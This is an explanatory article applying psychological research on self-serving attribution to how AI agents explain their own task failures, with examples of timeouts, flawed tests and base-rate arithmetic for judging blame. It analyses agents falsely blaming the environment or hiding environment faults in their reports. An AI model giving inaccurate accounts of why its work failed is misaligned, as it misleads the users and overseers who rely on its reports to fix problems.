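# Blaming the environment for failure in human accounts and AI agent reports

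## What counts as blaming the environment, and when it is right

Blaming the environment means explaining a failure by something outside the person or system that failed. Students do this when they call an exam unfair, as do drivers when they point to the state of the road. Software agents built on language models now give the same kind of explanations when a task goes wrong, and the people who receive them have to decide whether to believe them.

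When a program runs past its time limit and the system stops it, the agent that wrote the program may report a problem with the server, while a second agent reviewing the work reports a logic error in the code. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment on how a model's assigned role affects its explanations. Both accounts fit the evidence, since a timeout message records only that time ran out. Which account a user believes will determine whether they check the server or ask for new code.

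### Internal and external causes

Psychologists use the word attribution for a statement or belief about what caused an outcome. An educational psychology textbook from Lumen Learning describes attributions as personal beliefs, which may or may not be true.

Research on attributions goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, whose 1958 book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* examined how ordinary people explain behavior. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, quotes Heider's division between "factors within the person and factors within the environment." An internal attribution names the actor's own ability, effort or choices as the cause. An external attribution names something outside the actor. In the timeout case, the actor is the agent that wrote the program, so its account is external and the reviewer's is internal.

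Weiner calls this property of a cause its locus, and adds two more. Stability is whether the cause lasts, and controllability is whether anyone could have changed it. A briefly overloaded server is an external and unstable cause, so running the program again may be enough. A time limit that is too short is external and stable, so a second run will probably fail in the same way. Weiner (2018) also points out that an external cause can be under someone else's control, as when a student blames noisy roommates for a poor grade. Similarly, whoever set the time limit can change it, even if the agent cannot. A report that blames only "the environment" leaves out most of what the user needs to act.

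Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, argue that later researchers treated the internal-external division as the center of Heider's theory, when the distinction between intentional and unintentional behavior mattered more. Reisenzein and Rudolph, in *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology*, relay the same criticism. According to Malle and Ickes, Heider also separated the question of why someone succeeded or failed from the question of why someone acted as they did, which is a useful distinction for agents. "Why did the program time out?" is the first kind of question, and "Why did the agent blame the server?" is the second. Showing that the server was fine does not explain why the agent blamed it. The agent may have had no way to see how busy the server was.

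### Agents, tools, tests and specifications

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, calling tools and reading the results before it chooses the next step. A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format, for example to run a command or search a folder. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the output. A test, often itself a program, checks whether the result is acceptable. The task specification is the user's instruction plus any rules that come with it. The environment is everything a task depends on outside the agent's own decisions, mainly the tools, tests and task specification.

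An environment fault is a defect in a tool, test or instruction that would have made a competent attempt fail. The attempt need only be competent, because nearly any failure looks avoidable if one imagines a brilliant enough agent.

Li and colleagues give a clear example of a broken tool. In their set-up, one component searches documents for evidence, and a language model answers a question using what the search returns. Sometimes the search misses evidence that the answer requires, and then even a model that reasons perfectly has no sound way to reach the answer.

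As an example of a flawed test, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a benchmark problem about booking a flight. Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the booking policy to get the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test marked the attempt as a failure. Anthropic treats this as a limit of the test, which seems fair from the traveler's side. An airline might object to an agent exploiting loopholes in its policy, so whether the test was flawed depends on whose success it is supposed to measure.

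An ambiguous instruction is a more ordinary case. In a scenario that Li and colleagues generated for their experiment, one agent asks another to "clean up the code" in a file, mentioning dead imports and unused functions. The second agent deletes 12 lines of them and reports that it is done. According to the scenario's notes, the request probably also carried an unstated condition, that the code should keep working as before. The scenario is designed to support both the reading that the request was too vague and the reading that the second agent should have asked a question or taken a standard precaution.

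Time limits can also be at fault, which matters for the timeout case. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark for agents, adjusted the time, processing power and memory allowed for its tasks. Its maintainers report fewer agent timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. They also repaired some tasks and removed others, so the new limits may not explain the whole drop. Still, it seems likely that some of the earlier timeouts came from the set-up and would have stopped a reasonable program too.

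Faults in the environment are not always easy to separate from faults of the agent. Anthropic notes that agents change the state of their environment as they work, which lets early mistakes spread. If the agent in the timeout case had started twenty background processes and left them running, the server really would have been slow, but because of the agent. An error message from a tool is therefore not enough to show that the environment was at fault.

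Whether a cause counts as internal or external also depends on how the agent is defined. In one part of their study, Li and colleagues treat the whole system that searches and answers as the agent, so they class a failure to retrieve the right documents as internal. In another part they class missing evidence as external, because the agent is only the component that answers. Both definitions are reasonable, but anyone comparing figures on blame needs to know which one the researchers used.

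### Four possible cases

Once the cause of a failure is clear, one can compare it with the agent's account. The timeout case then has four possible outcomes.

| | Agent blames the environment | Agent does not blame the environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment at fault** | Correct blame: the server was overloaded, and the agent reports it | Unreported fault: the server was overloaded, and the agent apologizes for slow code |
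| **Agent at fault** | False blame: the code loops forever, and the agent reports a slow server | Admitted failure: the code loops forever, and the agent reports the loop |

Users tend to worry about false blame, which sends someone to inspect a working server while the faulty code stays in place. When an agent instead blames itself for a server fault, the error is easier to miss because an agent that takes responsibility sounds trustworthy. But the server remains broken for the next task, and the agent may spend its effort rewriting a working program.

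The second error can also do damage in training. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents from their own failures. The system requires a finding about the cause of a failure before the model learns from it, because the fact that something went wrong is not enough reason to change the model. Without that step, training could teach the model to work around a broken tool.

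The lower right cell simplifies what happens in practice. An agent that fails through its own error may admit it, give no cause, or never mention the failure, so an agent that doesn't blame the environment hasn't necessarily admitted its error.

### Failures with two causes

The table assumes that each failure has one cause, but many have more than one. Harold Kelley, a social psychologist who developed Heider's ideas, distinguished two ways people combine causes. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory in Psychology* illustrates them with athletes. A runner must be fit, motivated and well trained to win a marathon, so all of these causes are necessary. Either cheating or an accident could be sufficient to explain a failed drug test.

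When the agent's code and the server both contribute to a timeout, fixing either one may prevent it, or it may be necessary to fix both. Suppose the limit is 60 seconds, and the agent's program takes 50 seconds on a healthy server, where a better program would take 10. If the server runs at half speed, the agent's program takes 100 seconds and fails. A healthy server would have prevented the failure, and so would the better program, which would have finished in 20 seconds. If instead the code loops forever and the server has also crashed, either problem is enough to cause the failure, so fixing only one would not help.

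Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a real case close to the first situation. Agents run out of memory while installing software packages, before they have written any of the solution. The memory limit was tight, but a leaner approach would have fit within it. Whether this is an environment fault depends on whether a competent agent would have chosen the leaner approach, which people can reasonably dispute.

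One way to look for causes is to change one thing and run the task again. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tests navigation agents' errors this way. It replaces a wrong output with the correct one, lets the rest of the attempt play out, and counts the error as a cause if the failure becomes a success. The same test would identify both the server and the code as causes in the half-speed server example. It would identify neither the crashed server nor the endless loop, because after each repair the other problem would still be there.

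Researchers often avoid the problem by adopting a convention, which then affects what they can blame. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) follows a common one, in which annotators mark the earliest step whose error led to the failure. Each step in that scheme is an agent's output, so annotators cannot choose a server crash. Li and colleagues' rule instead favors external causes. They label a case external whenever the search misses necessary evidence, even if the model would also have reasoned badly with the full evidence.

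Other schemes allow for more than one cause. *RoboQuest* (2026), a study of robot agents, assigns a cause to each unmet requirement separately, because one attempt can fail in several ways. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, reports a primary cause and any secondary ones. *CARE* reruns failed cases, varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently, and labels a case "multi-cause or unknown" when this does not isolate the cause. When two problems are both real, that label is often more helpful to a user deciding what to repair than a confident choice of one.

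### Three rates

It is hard to judge one report without some idea of how often such reports are right. Three rates describe the situation. For a given set of failures, let *E* be a failure caused by an environment fault, *A* a failure caused by the agent, and *B* a report that blames the environment.

- The base rate is *e* = P(*E*), the share of all failures that environment faults caused.
- The reporting rate is *h* = P(*B* | *E*), the share of real environment faults that the agent reports.
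- The false-blame rate is *f* = P(*B* | *A*), the share of its own failures that the agent blames on the environment.

The vertical bar means "given," so *h* covers only failures that the environment caused and *f* only those that the agent caused. A failure with both causes counts under *E* if a competent attempt would also have failed, by the definition of an environment fault.

A user who reads "the server was slow" wants to know how likely such a statement is to be true. This is the precision of blame, P(*E* | *B*), the share of environment-blaming statements that are correct. It depends on *e* as well as on the agent's habits *h* and *f*, so the same agent's statements can be more credible in one workplace than in another.

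The base rate varies even between tasks of similar design. Li and colleagues ran their search-and-answer set-up on two collections of questions and sorted the failures by cause. On FinQA, which asks about financial data, they counted 1,472 external failures and 3,835 internal ones, so *e* = 1,472 / 5,307, or about 28%. On Spider, where the model has to write database queries, the counts were 385 and 1,669, or about 19%. These numbers come from one small model and a deliberately simple set-up, so they are weak evidence about agents at work. But a reporter that named every cause correctly would blame the environment for 28% of failures on FinQA and 19% on Spider, while being equally honest on both.

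### Why frequent blame does not prove bias

An agent may often blame its environment because the environment is often at fault. Imagine two agents that each fail 100 times and blame the environment 50 times. For the first agent, environment faults caused 50 of the failures. It reports 45 of them and wrongly blames the environment for 5 failures of its own (*e* = 0.5, *h* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1). For the second, environment faults caused only 10. It reports 5 of these and wrongly blames the environment for 45 of its own 90 failures (*e* = 0.1, *h* = 0.5, *f* = 0.5). Although both agents blame the environment equally often, 45 of the first agent's 50 complaints are correct, compared with only 5 of the second's. The second agent is as likely to blame the environment for its own failures as for failures the environment caused, so its complaints carry no information about the cause.

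We cannot tell these two agents apart by counting complaints. Someone has to find out what really caused a sample of the failures, including those for which the agent blamed itself or gave no cause. Otherwise no one finds the unreported faults, and *h* remains unknown.

An unbiased agent can still be wrong about why it failed. Bias makes mistakes lean in one direction, for example toward false blame, but an agent can make just as many mistakes that fall evenly on both sides. Honest mistakes are easy to make because the cause of a failure is often hidden. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a conventional program raises an error at the point where it fails, while an agent can fail silently and carry on. A bad decision at the seventh step may become visible only when tests fail much later. The review cites Who&When, a 2025 benchmark on which even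 the leading models of the time were poor at finding the step where an attempt went wrong. Newer models may do better, but they face the same problem when the record does not contain the cause.

If the reviewer in the timeout case reads the same transcript, it sees the same timeout message and code, so it too has to guess at the state of the server. It could find a real logic error that had nothing to do with the timeout. Even with no stake in the code, it would still need a record of the server's load, or a second run on a server known to be healthy, to tell whether the server was at fault.

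## How strongly people blame circumstances for their failures

Psychologists can partly avoid the problem of hidden causes by deciding in advance who will succeed and who will fail in a laboratory task, then comparing how the two groups explain the result. They have also collected explanations for outcomes they did not arrange, such as lost matches and poor company profits.

Most of these researchers have found a self-serving pattern, in which people attribute their successes to internal causes more than they do their failures. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) gives the example of drivers who blame accidents on the weather, their car or other drivers, but credit a narrow escape to their own alertness and skill. But the size of the pattern varies a great deal, and some groups hardly show it.

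### The standard experiment

Details differ between studies, but a typical experiment has four steps:

1. Participants take a test that they cannot easily mark for themselves, for example one that supposedly measures how well they judge other people's feelings.
2. The experimenter ignores the real scores and tells each participant, at random, that they did well or that they did badly.
3. Participants rate how much their ability, their effort, the difficulty of the test and luck each contributed to the result.
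4. The researcher treats ability and effort as internal causes and difficulty and luck as external ones, and compares the ratings of the two groups.

Because the feedback is random, the two groups are alike on average in every other way. If people in the success group give more weight to their ability, the reason cannot be that they are more able.

Because the experimenter caused every result, a participant who blames the test for a failure is closer to the truth than one who credits their own talent for a success, though neither could have known this. The experiment therefore measures how far explanations shift with the outcome, not how often people's excuses are false in ordinary life. The psychologists Dale Miller and Michael Ross pointed out in 1975 that this shift does not prove people are protecting their pride.

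Another limit is that a large gap between ratings after success and after failure is not in itself evidence that people make excuses. Suppose that people who have heard nothing about their result would rate internal causes at 5 out of 10. In one experiment, the average rises to 8 after success and stays at 5 after failure. In another, it stays at 5 after success and falls to 2 after failure. The gap is three points in both, but participants in the first experiment took extra credit when they succeeded, while only those in the second moved responsibility away from themselves when they failed. Researchers need a neutral comparison group to tell the two patterns apart.

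### What an effect size means

One researcher may use a 7-point scale and another a 100-point scale, so they cannot compare their gaps directly. They usually convert them to a standardized difference, written *d*:

*d* = (average internal rating after success − average internal rating after failure) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much ratings vary among people who had the same outcome. If the success group averages 6.5, the failure group averages 5, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* = (6.5 − 5) / 1.5 = 1. A *d* of zero means both groups gave the same average rating, and a negative *d* means people took more responsibility for failure than for success. By a common rule of thumb from the statistician Jacob Cohen, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

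If ratings in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the probability that a random person from the success group gives a more internal explanation than a random person from the failure group is Φ(*d* / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% when the groups don't differ and about 76% when *d* is 1. Even with a difference that large, the person from the failure group gives the more internal explanation in roughly a quarter of pairs.

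### The average across hundreds of studies

In their meta-analysis *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) combined 503 independent effect sizes from 266 studies. The positivity bias had an average effect size of *d* = 0.96 and appeared in nearly all samples.

In an honors thesis, Coalson gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.02 for that average. The interval is narrow because there were so many studies. It describes only how precisely Mezulis and colleagues estimated the mean, and several individual groups fell far outside it.

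| Sample | Average *d* | Approximate share of pairs that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 0.96 | 75% |
| United States | 1.05 | 77% |
| Western | 0.70 | 69% |
| Asian | 0.30 | 58% |
| People without psychopathology | 1.28 | 82% |
| Community samples | 1.08 | 78% |
| People with psychopathology | 0.48 | 63% |
| People with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder | 0.55 | 65% |
| People with anxiety | 0.46 | 63% |
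| People with depression | 0.21 | 56% |

The effect sizes in the table come from Mezulis and colleagues, and the last column shows the result of applying the formula above to each one. They also found that the effects were largest among children and older adults.

The cultural difference is large. A *d* of 0.30 is less than a third of the American figure, though in the same direction. Shepperd and colleagues connect the difference to self-worth, which depends more on individual accomplishment in Western cultures than in Eastern ones. They also cite research in which people from Eastern cultures seemed more inclined to favor their group, crediting the group for its successes and blaming outside causes for its failures.

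Part of the cultural difference may also come from what people are willing to say publicly. Shepperd and colleagues describe research by Kudo and Numazaki (2003), who found that participants in Eastern cultures, which value modesty, gave less self-serving explanations in public than in private. A questionnaire that participants expect others to read could therefore make the self-serving pattern look weaker than it is.

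People with depression came closest to explaining good and bad events in the same way, so the tendency to explain them differently is not a fixed feature of human judgment. Their explanations are not necessarily more accurate, because the real causes of someone's successes and failures may well differ, and a person who explains both alike would then be wrong about at least some of them.

Learning about self-serving bias does not seem to make people suspect it in themselves. Coalson cites a 1996 study by Friedrich in which people who had just learned about the bias rated themselves less prone to it than the average person.

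### Athletes explaining wins and losses

Researchers can study the pattern outside the laboratory in sport, where outcomes are real and athletes care about them. Allen, Robson and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases in the competitive context*, combined 69 studies with 160 effect sizes and 10,515 athletes. They report standardized mean differences, which can be read the same way as *d*.

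Athletes tended to attribute their own successes to internal factors and their failures to external ones, with an average difference of 0.62. The difference for team results was almost the same (0.63) when researchers asked whether the cause lay inside or outside the team. By the formula above, about two-thirds of pairs would fit the pattern in either case.

Allen and colleagues also found that athletes claimed more personal responsibility for their team's successes than for its failures, but the average difference was only 0.28. That average comes from just four effect sizes, so it is much less certain than the other two.

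The review found some publication bias, the tendency for studies with a clear effect to be published more often than studies without one. This bias usually makes the published average too high, so the true figure for athletes may be somewhat below 0.62. Results also varied between studies, and Allen and colleagues identified the athletes' sex, level of performance and region of the world as important sources of the variation.

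*Self‐Serving Attributions For Performance In Naturalistic Settings* (Mullen and Riordan, 1988), a meta-analysis, separated the causes that athletes named for their performance. It included 21 tests each for ability, effort, task difficulty and luck, and seven for a general internal-external scale. The self-serving difference was moderate for ability and the general scale, and small for effort, task difficulty and luck.

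Athletes' ratings of difficulty and luck, the circumstances a losing athlete would blame, changed only a little with the result. What they said about their own ability changed more. An athlete can produce that change without blaming circumstances, by claiming talent after a win or not mentioning a lack of it after a loss. If the same holds elsewhere, people may blame their circumstances less than the overall averages suggest.

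Mullen and Riordan also found a stronger pattern in larger teams and when the questions concerned the team instead of the individual. The second difference does not appear in the newer review, where the averages for personal and team results are nearly equal. That review probably deserves more weight on this point because it is more recent and draws on more results.

### When failure threatens a person's self-image

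The same person may make an excuse for one failure and accept responsibility for another. In *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias*, Campbell and Sedikides (1999) tried to explain this variation. They gathered 14 conditions from earlier experiments that might strengthen or weaken the bias, including the importance of the task, people's expectations, self-esteem, mood and status, and whether they had chosen the task.

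They then sorted the levels of each condition by how much each level threatened a person's view of themselves. Failing an important task, for example, is more threatening than failing a trivial one. Their meta-analysis supported the prediction that people show a stronger self-serving pattern under high threat than low threat.

A 1976 experiment described by Shepperd and colleagues illustrates the effect of importance. Some participants heard that their test had well-established validity, while others heard that it was new and nobody yet knew whether it was valid. Participants explained their results in a more self-serving way when they believed the test was valid. A low score on an unproven test is weak evidence about a person, so there is less reason to make excuses for it.

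People who expect to do well tend to give internal explanations for success and external ones for failure, whereas people who expect to do badly show a weaker pattern and sometimes the reverse. Shepperd and colleagues use this to explain why several early studies found a stronger pattern in men. The tasks included some on which men were more likely to expect success, such as a dart game. On tasks where women were the ones who expected success, they gave more self-serving explanations than men did.

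This also shows a weakness in the idea of threat. Failure may be more painful for someone who expected to succeed, but it may also be more surprising, and surprise is an ordinary reason to look for an unusual cause. Grouping the conditions together as threats does not show whether pain or surprise leads people to blame circumstances. Campbell and Sedikides' result is therefore more useful for predicting when people make excuses than for explaining why they do.

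An audience can also make people explain their results in less flattering ways. Shepperd and colleagues point out that a flattering explanation is risky because somebody may challenge it. In experiments they review, people with high social anxiety accepted more responsibility for failure and claimed less credit for success than people with low social anxiety, especially when they believed that experts would evaluate them immediately or expected to take the test again. In another experiment, participants claimed less credit for a group's success when they thought the whole group would see their claims than when they thought the claims would stay private.

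These findings suggest that expecting a check can change how people explain a result, at least among those who worry about disapproval. They do not show that the explanations become more accurate, since a nervous participant who takes the blame for a randomly assigned failure is also wrong about its cause.

### Why the estimates differ

The overall average of 0.96 and the figure of 0.62 for athletes may look like competing answers, but they measure somewhat different things.

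Mezulis and colleagues defined the pattern broadly, as seeing the causes of good events as more internal, more stable and more global than the causes of bad ones. A global cause is one that affects many parts of a person's life. If a runner says she lost because she slept badly the night before, her explanation is internal, so on a simple internal-external scale she has accepted responsibility. But a bad night is temporary and affects little beyond the race. If she puts her wins down to lasting talent, the contrast counts toward the broader pattern, even though she has blamed nothing outside herself.

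The evidence of failure also differs. A laboratory participant may have only the experimenter's word that they failed, while an athlete has usually seen the whole match, as have teammates, opponents and perhaps a crowd. An implausible excuse is harder to defend in front of people who were there.

Yet nobody assigns victories at random in sport, so the real causes of winning and losing can also contribute to the difference. A player who loses to a much better opponent can say "she was too good" or "I was not good enough." Both statements describe the same gap in ability, but a researcher would probably code the first as external and the second as internal. Some of the 0.62 may therefore reflect which of two true descriptions players choose.

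A set of studies with more American participants would tend to have a higher average than one with more Asian participants. Tasks that people consider a serious measure of their ability should also produce a higher average than casual games. Publication bias may raise any of these averages, as Allen and colleagues found in sport.

No single number therefore describes how strongly people blame circumstances. An estimate from a similar group in a similar situation is a better guide to a person's explanations than the overall average, but it still describes only a tendency. It cannot be converted into the false-blame rate, because *d* compares ratings after success and failure, and calculating the false-blame rate requires knowing who or what caused each failure.

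### Actors and observers

In 1971, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own conduct by their circumstances, while observers explain the same conduct by the person's traits. Psychologists long assumed that this difference, now known as the actor-observer asymmetry, was real. For example, a man who snaps at a colleague might attribute it to his deadline, while the colleague thinks he is bad-tempered.

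Textbooks treated the actor-observer asymmetry as well established for decades. In *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (2006), Bertram Malle combined the results of 173 published studies and found almost no asymmetry on average, with effect sizes from −0.016 to 0.095 depending on the measure. Even at the top of that range, actor and observer would differ in the predicted direction in about 53% of pairs, compared with 50% if there were no asymmetry.

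The average is near zero because it combines two opposite results that largely cancel out. Actors gave more situational explanations than observers for negative events, but for positive events they gave more weight to their own qualities than observers did. For example, a student who fails an exam may say that the questions were unfair, while a classmate may say that he did not study. If he passes, he may credit his hard work, while the classmate may say that the exam was easy.

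Malle's result suggests that the actor's position matters less than whether the event reflects well on the actor, so it fits the self-serving pattern better than it fits the original claim. It also means that observers are not a neutral standard for measuring the actor's bias. The classmate who calls the exam easy may be just as wrong as the student who calls it unfair. The timeout case is a failure, and for failures people do differ in the expected direction.

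Malle also found the asymmetry in a few conditions, including studies that described the other person as highly unusual, studies of hypothetical events, and studies in which the actor and observer knew each other well. It appeared as well when researchers coded explanations people gave in their own words. This is a reason for some caution in applying results from rating scales to written reports, where people choose what to mention.

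### Letters to shareholders

A company's annual report usually contains a letter to shareholders, in which management describes how the company did and often why. These letters are more like ordinary work reports than laboratory questionnaires are, because their writers choose which outcomes to discuss and can leave out a cause.

Researchers study the letters using content analysis, which means sorting statements into categories by fixed rules. A coder looks for sentences that explain a result, and records whether the result was favorable and whether the stated cause was inside or outside the company. "Our new products raised sales" would count as an internal explanation of a favorable result, and "weak demand reduced profits" as an external explanation of an unfavorable one. The researcher can then compare how often the company names each kind of cause for favorable and unfavorable results.

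*The Justification of Organizational Performance in Annual Report Narratives* (Frinhani Tessarolo, Sanches Pagliarussi and Mattos da Luz, 2010) reviews the main studies and adds a new one. Among these studies, James Bettman and Barton Weitz (1983) found the typical self-serving pattern in letters to shareholders. So did Staw, MacKechnie and Puffer (1983) in *The justification of organizational performance*. They had also expected a company's performance to determine the kinds of explanation it gave, but it did not.

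Bettman and Weitz also considered whether the economy was doing well or badly. In a bad year, a company with poor results can point to more plausible outside causes. The explanations of unfavorable results were consistent with this, while the explanations of favorable ones looked more like an effort to take credit. A company may therefore blame the economy partly because the economy is weak, though checking whether a particular excuse is true takes a different kind of study.

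Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated the study in Singapore with 208 annual reports: 94 from 1985, a bad year for the economy, and 114 from 1994, a good one. He found the same general pattern of self-serving explanations. According to Frinhani Tessarolo and colleagues, his data also gave stronger support to the idea that managers were responding to the information they had. The replication shows that the pattern in company letters is not confined to the United States, even if psychological studies find less of it in Asian samples.

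Results from Brazil are harder to reconcile with this idea. Frinhani Tessarolo and colleagues coded letters from 49 companies in 2002, a bad year, and 2003, a good one. Companies with positive results blamed the environment for negative effects in about the same proportion in both years, although they should have done so less in 2003 if they blamed it only when it deserved blame. Companies also tried to present a positive image when their results were poor in a clearly favorable year. However, the sample was small, and the results only partly supported the researchers' hypotheses. The comparison is also rough, because a company can face a bad market in a good year for the economy.

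Clapham and Schwenk (1991), in *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance*, looked for signs of deliberate image management in heavily regulated companies' letters to shareholders. They chose these companies because a regulator should find it easier to notice a misleading explanation, so executives who made excuses to impress readers would be expected to make fewer of them. But executives in these companies also tended to take credit for good results and blame the environment for poor ones. This is some evidence against deliberate image management, though shareholders read the letters too, and executives may have thought the excuses were worth making for them.

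### Companies that accept the blame

Salancik and Meindl examined the reasons that chief executives gave for their firms' performance over 18 years of annual reports. The executives generally tended to take credit for good outcomes and blame the environment for bad ones. But managers of firms with unstable results claimed responsibility for both good and bad outcomes more than managers of firms with stable results did. They also seemed reluctant to blame poor results on events they could not control.

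Salancik and Meindl argue that these managers avoid blaming circumstances precisely because their results swing in ways they may not control. A manager who says that the market caused a loss also admits that the market could cause another. Taking responsibility makes the manager appear in charge and able to fix the problem. On this interpretation, accepting blame can be as strategic as avoiding it, and both can mislead readers about the cause.

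Investors may reward companies that admit responsibility for poor performance. Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens studied 21 years of shareholder letters from 14 companies in pharmaceuticals, food and beverages, and industrial equipment. The Business Journal reported that companies that attributed poor performance to internal causes, such as managers' bad decisions, had higher stock prices one year later. The researchers' explanation, which resembles Salancik and Meindl's, is that claiming responsibility makes an organization appear more in control.

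The study covered only 14 companies and did not randomly assign explanations, so it does not show that the admissions raised the stock price. Managers may find it easier to admit a mistake after they have corrected it, and the correction may be what helped the company. Still, if readers trust people who accept blame, managers have a reason to accept it even when something else caused the failure, which would leave the real cause unreported.

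### Explanations that name no one

Counting internal and external explanations also misses cases where a company gives neither. Frinhani Tessarolo and colleagues describe a study of company reports in which Clatworthy and Jones (2003) found that companies generally avoided stating causes explicitly. The companies most often dealt with bad news by blaming nothing in particular.

Walter Aerts found in 1994 that companies tended to explain good performance in terms of cause and effect, but to describe poor performance in technical accounting language. For example, a company might write that profit fell because of higher depreciation, the accounting charge for equipment losing value over time. This may be true, but a reader can't tell from it whether the company bought the wrong machines or new regulations forced it to replace the old ones. Aerts argued that such language makes it harder to notice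 that a company is making excuses.

In a later study, Aerts found that companies' explanations stayed very similar from year to year. He attributed this partly to organizational habit, as companies reuse the way they have written earlier reports. If so, when a company blames "difficult market conditions" in its letter, readers may learn little about the market or management's motives, since the company might have written the same thing anyway. However, in 2005 he reported that companies listed on a stock exchange were more defensive about negative results than unlisted ones.

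A coder who counts only open excuses would record few of them in a shareholder letter full of accounting terms. Every statement in the letter may be true, but shareholders still wouldn't know what went wrong.

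## Telling a biased explanation from an honest mistake

A student who blames an unfair exam for her failing grade may be wrong for several reasons. She may have overestimated how well prepared she was and drawn a sensible conclusion from that. She may want to avoid thinking badly of herself. Or she may know she did not study and hope her parents will believe her. She says the same thing in each case, so researchers who only count excuses cannot tell these reasons apart.

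What would help depends on why the student gave a wrong explanation. If she made an honest mistake, showing her the questions she got wrong may correct it. If she is protecting her pride, she may find fault with that evidence too. If she is lying, she already knows that her explanation is false.

### Why people who expect success blame the test

Miller and Ross concluded in their 1975 review, *Self-serving biases in the attribution of causality*, that existing experiments gave good evidence that people take credit for success, but little evidence that they shift blame for failure. They also argued that people could show this pattern without wanting to look good or feel good.

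One reason is that people usually expect to succeed. Shepperd and colleagues explain that people who succeed as expected do not look for a new explanation. They credit whatever led them to expect success, often their ability and effort. People who fail unexpectedly do look for a cause, and ability and effort seem unlikely because they were the grounds for expecting success.

People also notice whether their results change when they change what they do. Shepperd and colleagues give the example of a boy who asks a girl for a date and is turned down. He showers and asks again, then tries a new haircut, different clothes and flowers. If she still says no, he may reasonably conclude that the problem is not with him. Someone whose results improve as they try harder can see that their effort makes a difference.

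Miller and Ross argued that people misjudge how much control they have. They tend to count how often they got the result they wanted instead of comparing what happens with and without their action. A gardener may credit daily watering for her healthy plants even though her neighbor's unwatered plants are just as healthy. She could make this mistake in reasoning even if she took no pride in her gardening.

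A small calculation can make the argument about expectations exact. Suppose a student fails an exam if she is unprepared or if the exam is unfair, and otherwise passes. Two students each think there is a 20% chance that the exam will be unfair, whether or not they are prepared. One is 90% sure that she is prepared, and the other is only 50% sure. Both fail, and both update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

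| After failing | Confident student | Doubtful student |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the exam was unfair | 71% | 33% |
| Probability that she was unprepared | 36% | 83% |

The percentages in each column add up to more than 100 because both causes can be present. The confident student put her chance of failing at 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the probability she assigns to an unfair exam, given that she failed, is 0.20 / 0.28, or about 71%. She mainly blames the exam and the doubtful student mainly blames herself, although neither has reasoned incorrectly or favored a flattering answer.

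The confident student's explanation depends on whether her 90% confidence that she was prepared was justified. If nine in ten students who feel as she does really are prepared, and one exam in five really is unfair, then students like her will be right about 71% of the time when they blame the exam. If only half of them are prepared, they will be right 33% of the time but still believe they are right 71% of the time. In the second case, her mistake was being too confident before the exam, so studying how she explained the failure would not reveal it.

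Similarly, the agent whose program timed out has some reason to suspect the server if nearly all its earlier programs ran well within the limit. If it only assumes its programs are fast, it may blame the server just as readily and be wrong much more often.

### Why the dispute over motives was hard to settle

Several psychologists defended the idea that people explain failures in ways that protect their self-esteem or reputation. Miller and Ross had argued that when people accept blame for failure, this is evidence against such a motive. Gifford Weary Bradley replied in 1978 that these people could still be protecting their reputation, because an audience may dislike boasting or see through an excuse. In his 1979 review, *Attribution of Success and Failure Revisited*, Miron Zuckerman found the self-serving pattern for both success and failure in most types of experiment, and concluded that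 motives played a part.

Michael Ross himself soon published evidence for motives. In *Facilitation of ego-biased attributions by means of self-serving observer feedback*, Sicoly and Ross (1977) told 70 women that they had either succeeded or failed on a test of social sensitivity, then asked how responsible they were for the result. The women showed both self-enhancing and self-protective biases, which Sicoly and Ross thought were hard to explain without motives.

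In 1982, Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued in *Attribution bias* that experiments of this kind could not settle the question, because both theories were too flexible. A supporter of the motivational theory can say that people who blame the test are protecting their self-esteem, and that people who blame themselves may be trying to look modest. A supporter of the cognitive theory, which relies only on how people process information, can say instead that the first group expected to succeed and the second expected to fail.

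The experiment with the supposedly valid test also fits both explanations, since participants may have had firmer expectations about an established test as well as more pride at stake. An experiment could separate the two only by holding expectations constant while changing how much the result matters to the person's self-image. Economists later ran a similar experiment.

Shepperd and colleagues think a biased explanation can come from both motives and reasoning, because a motive can affect how a person reasons. They describe a student who fails an exam, asks herself, "Am I smart?" and searches her memory for times when she did well. If she had asked "Am I stupid?" instead, she would have searched for times when she did badly. Both searches can turn up real evidence, so she may feel objective either way.

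People also apply a stricter standard of proof to conclusions they don't want to accept. Shepperd and colleagues, drawing on the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, suggest that people ask whether they *can* believe a welcome conclusion, but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one. Adequate evidence is enough for the first question, while the second requires evidence that leaves no alternative. Shepperd and colleagues can think of no reason other than motivation for using two standards.

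If they are right, the content of an explanation is a poor guide to bias, and it is better to look at how the person reached it. Suppose a programmer checks the test for faults whenever her code fails but never when it passes. Every fault she finds may be real, but she will miss all the faulty tests that passed bad code, and will come to believe that faulty tests mostly work against her.

### What people believe and what they tell others

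It is easier to find out whether people believe their own explanations, because researchers can change the consequences of lying. In one technique, the bogus pipeline, researchers attach participants to an impressive machine and convince them, falsely, that it can detect their real opinions. Participants who believe this have a reason to answer truthfully, because they expect the machine to expose a lie.

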